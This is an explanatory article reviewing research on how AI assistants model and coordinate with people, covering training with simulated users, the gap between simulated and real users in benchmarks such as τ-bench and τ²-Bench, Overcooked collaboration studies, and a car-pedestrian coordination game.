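The task result depends on how well the final product matches a reference solution. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1, and the penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives her code immediately but assumes she wants common words removed. The other first asks about her preferences. A language model scoring only helpfulness rated the immediate code higher. Both replies scored zero on a check of the code itself, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second contained none. When the simulation ran two or three turns further, the question earned a much higher reward, because the user's answers led to correct code.

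This reward depends on how the simulated user answers. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a correct result earns a reward of 1, and asking a question reduces the reward by 0.2 to account for the time and patience it takes. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. Suppose also that the user answers clearly with probability *q*, and the assistant has to guess otherwise. Asking then earns an average of *q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) − 0.2, or 0.3 + 0.5*q*, which is better than guessing only when *q* is above 0.4. An assistant trained with a simulated user who always answers clearly will learn to ask, for an average reward of 0.8. With a real user who answers clearly 30 per cent of the time, asking will earn it an average of 0.45, less than it would get by guessing.

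Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model and compared it with the original model and with a version instructed to ask questions. With simulated users, the best version of the trained model solved 13.0 per cent of coding problems, compared with 11.0 per cent for the instructed version, and 16.5 per cent of maths problems, compared with 12.5 per cent. Their reported average improvement of 18.5 per cent is relative, so it looks larger than the change in the share of problems solved.

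The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Each conversation had at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. People took longest with the version instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it kept asking the same ones. Some users of the trained model also had to repeat information.

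About 57 per cent of people rated their document as very good after working with the trained model, compared with 39 per cent for the original model. People were rating their own work, and answering thoughtful questions about a story may make someone think better of it. But that effect is less likely to explain the time saved, and the study is good evidence that training with a simulated user can help real ones. It covered a single conversation of about half an hour, so it doesn't show how people would write to the assistant after a month of use.

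### How simulated users differ from real ones

An assistant trained with a poor imitation of people can still help them, as the Overcooked agents did. But developers also use simulated users to decide whether an assistant is good enough, and there the differences between simulated and real users can mislead them directly.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured these differences on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. They had 451 people take the simulated customer's place in 165 tasks, with the same AI agent on the other side, and compared them with 31 simulators. Their index, from 0 to 100, averages six scores:

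- how users express themselves
- how much information they give at a time
- how they ask for and give clarification
- how they react to the agent's errors
- how they rate the agent
- how often the agent succeeds with them

For the first four, they compare how often a habit appears in people's messages and in a simulator's. If people thanked the agent in 10 per cent of their messages and a simulator did so in 30 per cent, the score for that habit would be 2 × 10 / (10 + 30), or 50 out of 100. Groups of people compared with one another averaged 92.7 on the whole index, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

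The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and tried something else when the agent made a mistake, where people would object. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The simulators also rated the agent too generously. The human participants may themselves have been milder than real customers, because they were playing customers from written instructions and had no actual problem, such as lost luggage, to be angry about.

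Other studies have also found a large gap between real and simulated users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing, two kinds of task used to train CollabLLM. The simulators missed some common behaviours and invented others. Combining two simulators with complementary habits was a first step towards closing the gap, much as a varied pool of partners helps in Overcooked. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found significant differences and some similarities between people and simulated users in nearly identical conditions.

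Better instructions may not be enough to make a simulator realistic. In *AutoSim* (2026), which concerns people searching for information, simulated users wrote an average of 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. Telling the simulator to be brief changed the word count, but a program given one simulated and one real session could still identify the simulated one at least 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Only further training of the simulator closed the gap.

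That remedy doesn't always work. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained specifically to imitate users or behave like people, and the best scored 67.2, below many general-purpose models. An ordinary model with seven billion parameters scored 69.5, so size doesn't explain the result. The specialised models may have learned from conversations too unlike customer service.

As with pedestrians, an error in the human model matters only if it changes what the AI should do. An assistant can probably treat a wordy request and a terse one alike if both contain the same information. But if simulated users give every detail at the start, the assistant learns that it rarely needs to ask questions, and if they answer every question patiently, it learns that asking has little downside. The first error encourages too few questions and the second too many, so developers can't predict which problem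 their assistant will have just from knowing that simulators are unrealistic.

### When the user has to act as well

In the writing study, the assistant could produce the document itself once it knew what the person wanted. But a technical support agent can't switch off airplane mode on a customer's phone, so it has to get the customer to do it.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes 114 telephone-support tasks of this kind. The agent can look up the customer's account and change settings such as roaming. The simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1, can check the status bar and change the phone's settings. Neither can see everything the other sees, and both succeed only if the phone works at the end. The customer doesn't need to model the agent, only to be willing to follow its instructions, so the agent has to lead.

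Barres and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which the agent controlled the phone too. Having to guide a customer lowered the success rate by 18 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 25 per cent for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. These figures appear to be percentage points, in which case GPT-4.1 solved about 52 per cent of the tasks alone and 34 per cent with a customer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49 per cent with a customer. These scores date from June 2025, and newer models may do much better.

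The drop reflects more than the difficulty of coordination. When the agent worked alone, it received a summary of the problem and the conditions for success, which it otherwise had to find out from the customer. Some failures with a customer also came from not knowing the solution, since both models did better when they received the full list of correct steps in advance. With a customer, they almost never succeeded in tasks that needed more than seven actions, but they also did worse on these tasks than on shorter ones when working alone.

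Barres and colleagues made their simulated customer more reliable by limiting what it could do. It made mistakes in 16 per cent of the conversations they checked, compared with 40 per cent for the simulated shoppers in the older retail tasks. But it acted only when the agent asked it to, whereas a real customer may restart the phone halfway through without telling the agent. The agents tended to do better with a simulated office worker who was comfortable with phones than with a retired librarian who was not. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice. An agent guiding a novice, who may not know what a status bar is, needs to model what the novice understands as well as what the novice will do.

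### Which partner's understanding improves the result?

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language-model partner does better with an explicit model of the person. Sixty-eight people made burgers with a GPT-4o mini agent in a shared kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Each person played six games. In three of them, every 75 time steps the agent wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as which orders she completed first, and used it to choose its own tasks. In the other three, this feature was off.

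The description made no significant difference to the team's best score. Among people who could not exchange messages with the agent, the averages were 181 with the description and 177 without it. People did feel the agent understood them better with the description (p < .001), though the effect was fairly small.

This doesn't show that a human model is useless, because the simpler agent still received the recent history of the game, including its partner's actions, and could respond to them. The experiment therefore compared an agent that wrote down its conclusions about the person with one that did not. People also watched the agent and adjusted to it, which may have made up for whatever the simpler version missed.

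A test that replaced the human partner with a program fits that explanation but can't confirm it. The agent averaged 136 when it wrote descriptions and 115.5 when it didn't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but each average comes from only ten games. A rough test based on the reported spread of scores gives a p-value of about .12, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

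In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) had 667 people answer reasoning questions alone and with a language model, and estimated each person's skill at solving problems separately from their skill at working with AI. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better than other participants when working with the AI, but not when working alone.

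Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* illustrates this skill with participants' prompts. Some participants wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others told the model that they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation suited to a 12-year-old. On their own, people got about 56 per cent of the questions right, and the weaker of the two models got 39 per cent. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with that model still improved people's performance by 23 percentage points.

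People's skill at reading others wasn't randomly assigned, so a related skill, such as clear writing, may explain part of the result. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's replies to the same person varied with how much that person considered the AI's perspective at the time. A fixed trait such as education can't explain this variation, but harder questions might, if they lead people to write worse messages and also get worse replies.

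The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ in what each partner can see. In the kitchen, both partners could see every ingredient and every move, so either could adjust to the other. In a chat, the assistant knows only what the person has written, and it can't use a general model of people to work out which question someone forgot to paste in. One-sided modelling can still work there if the assistant notices that something is missing and asks for it, as CollabLLM learned to do. Researchers could test how well this works by giving people either an ordinary assistant or one trained to ask. If asking can replace the person's own skill at taking another's perspective, people who are poor at it should gain the most.

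### Teaching a model social norms

People have time to correct a misunderstanding in conversation, but only a few seconds in traffic. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied a game in which one player controls a car and the other a pedestrian whose paths cross. Like the merging of two lanes, it is a version of Chicken. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, both lose all their points, and then the driver loses another 100 and the pedestrian another 150.

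The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between people and compared the good ones with the bad ones. They describe three principles that set them apart:

| Principle | How they measured it | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictability | How soon it becomes clear who will cross first | Both hesitate or form conflicting expectations |
| Value alignment | Whether one player's insistence matches the other's willingness to yield | Both race ahead or both hold back |
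| Advantage awareness | Whether the player with the better position and speed goes first | Neither takes the role that the situation suggests |

For the first principle, a network estimated the probabilities of three outcomes: the car crosses first, the pedestrian crosses first, or they collide. The measure is the *entropy* of these probabilities, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is high when the outcome is uncertain. If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, it is 0.57. In good rounds the entropy fell early, while in rounds that ended in a collision it stayed high until late.

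For the second principle, they gave each player an angle from 0 degrees for complete selfishness to 90 for complete altruism. In good rounds, the two angles soon added up to about 90 because one player pressed ahead as the other gave way. The third principle determines who goes ahead and who gives way. It works like a Schelling focal point because both players can see who is closer and faster.

Yang and colleagues added the principles to the instructions of five language models. They first had each model take over from a recorded player for two seconds at a time, while the other player's movements were also recorded and could not respond to the model. With only a description of the task, three of the models raised the risk of collision without becoming more likely to cross first. With the principles, those three had a lower collision risk than people did and were as likely to cross first.

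The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under different instructions. People then played with these programs. Yang and colleagues report that the one based on the principles earned a total, with its partner, 43 per cent higher than pairs of people had earned in the original recordings. Its partners averaged 68 points. That figure and the reported percentages are enough to work out roughly what each side earned:

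| Instructions to the original model | Program's points | Person's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task only | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Infer the other player's intention before acting | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Put avoiding a collision first | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| Follow the three principles | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| None (two people) | 42 | 42 | 84 |

The program that put safety first beat pairs of people by about 28 per cent, so much of the 43 per cent may come from crashing less. A single collision leaves a pair with −250 points, while a perfect round earns at most 150. The principles added about 12 per cent to what caution alone achieved. The comparison with pairs of people is also less reliable than the comparisons between programs, because it uses rounds recorded earlier.

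When instructed to infer the other player's intention, the model finished well ahead of the person, 48 points to 32. This is a general-sum game, so an agent that expects the other player to give way can gain by going first. The principles given to the model specified which player should give way and that the model should make this clear early. They did not call for a more accurate prediction of the person.

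The evidence that each principle prevents its own kind of failure is uneven. Adding any one of them lowered the estimated risk of collision, and adding all three lowered it most. Advantage awareness has the clearest separate role. Programs without it scored worse when they played copies of themselves, because two identical players had no way to decide who should go first. The evidence linking the other two principles to particular failures comes mainly from how the recorded rounds unfolded.

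In games between programs, agents that imitated the recordings never performed as well as the program based on the principles. Imitating only the best rounds worked less well than imitating a wider range, probably because the agent then had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. Like the behaviour-cloned models in Overcooked, these agents had learned what people usually do, which was little help once a round went wrong.

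Yang and colleagues mixed partners during the original recordings so that players could not learn one another's habits. The principles therefore describe how strangers cross safely. A person who met the same program every day might notice that she usually comes out ahead of it and start to take more risks.
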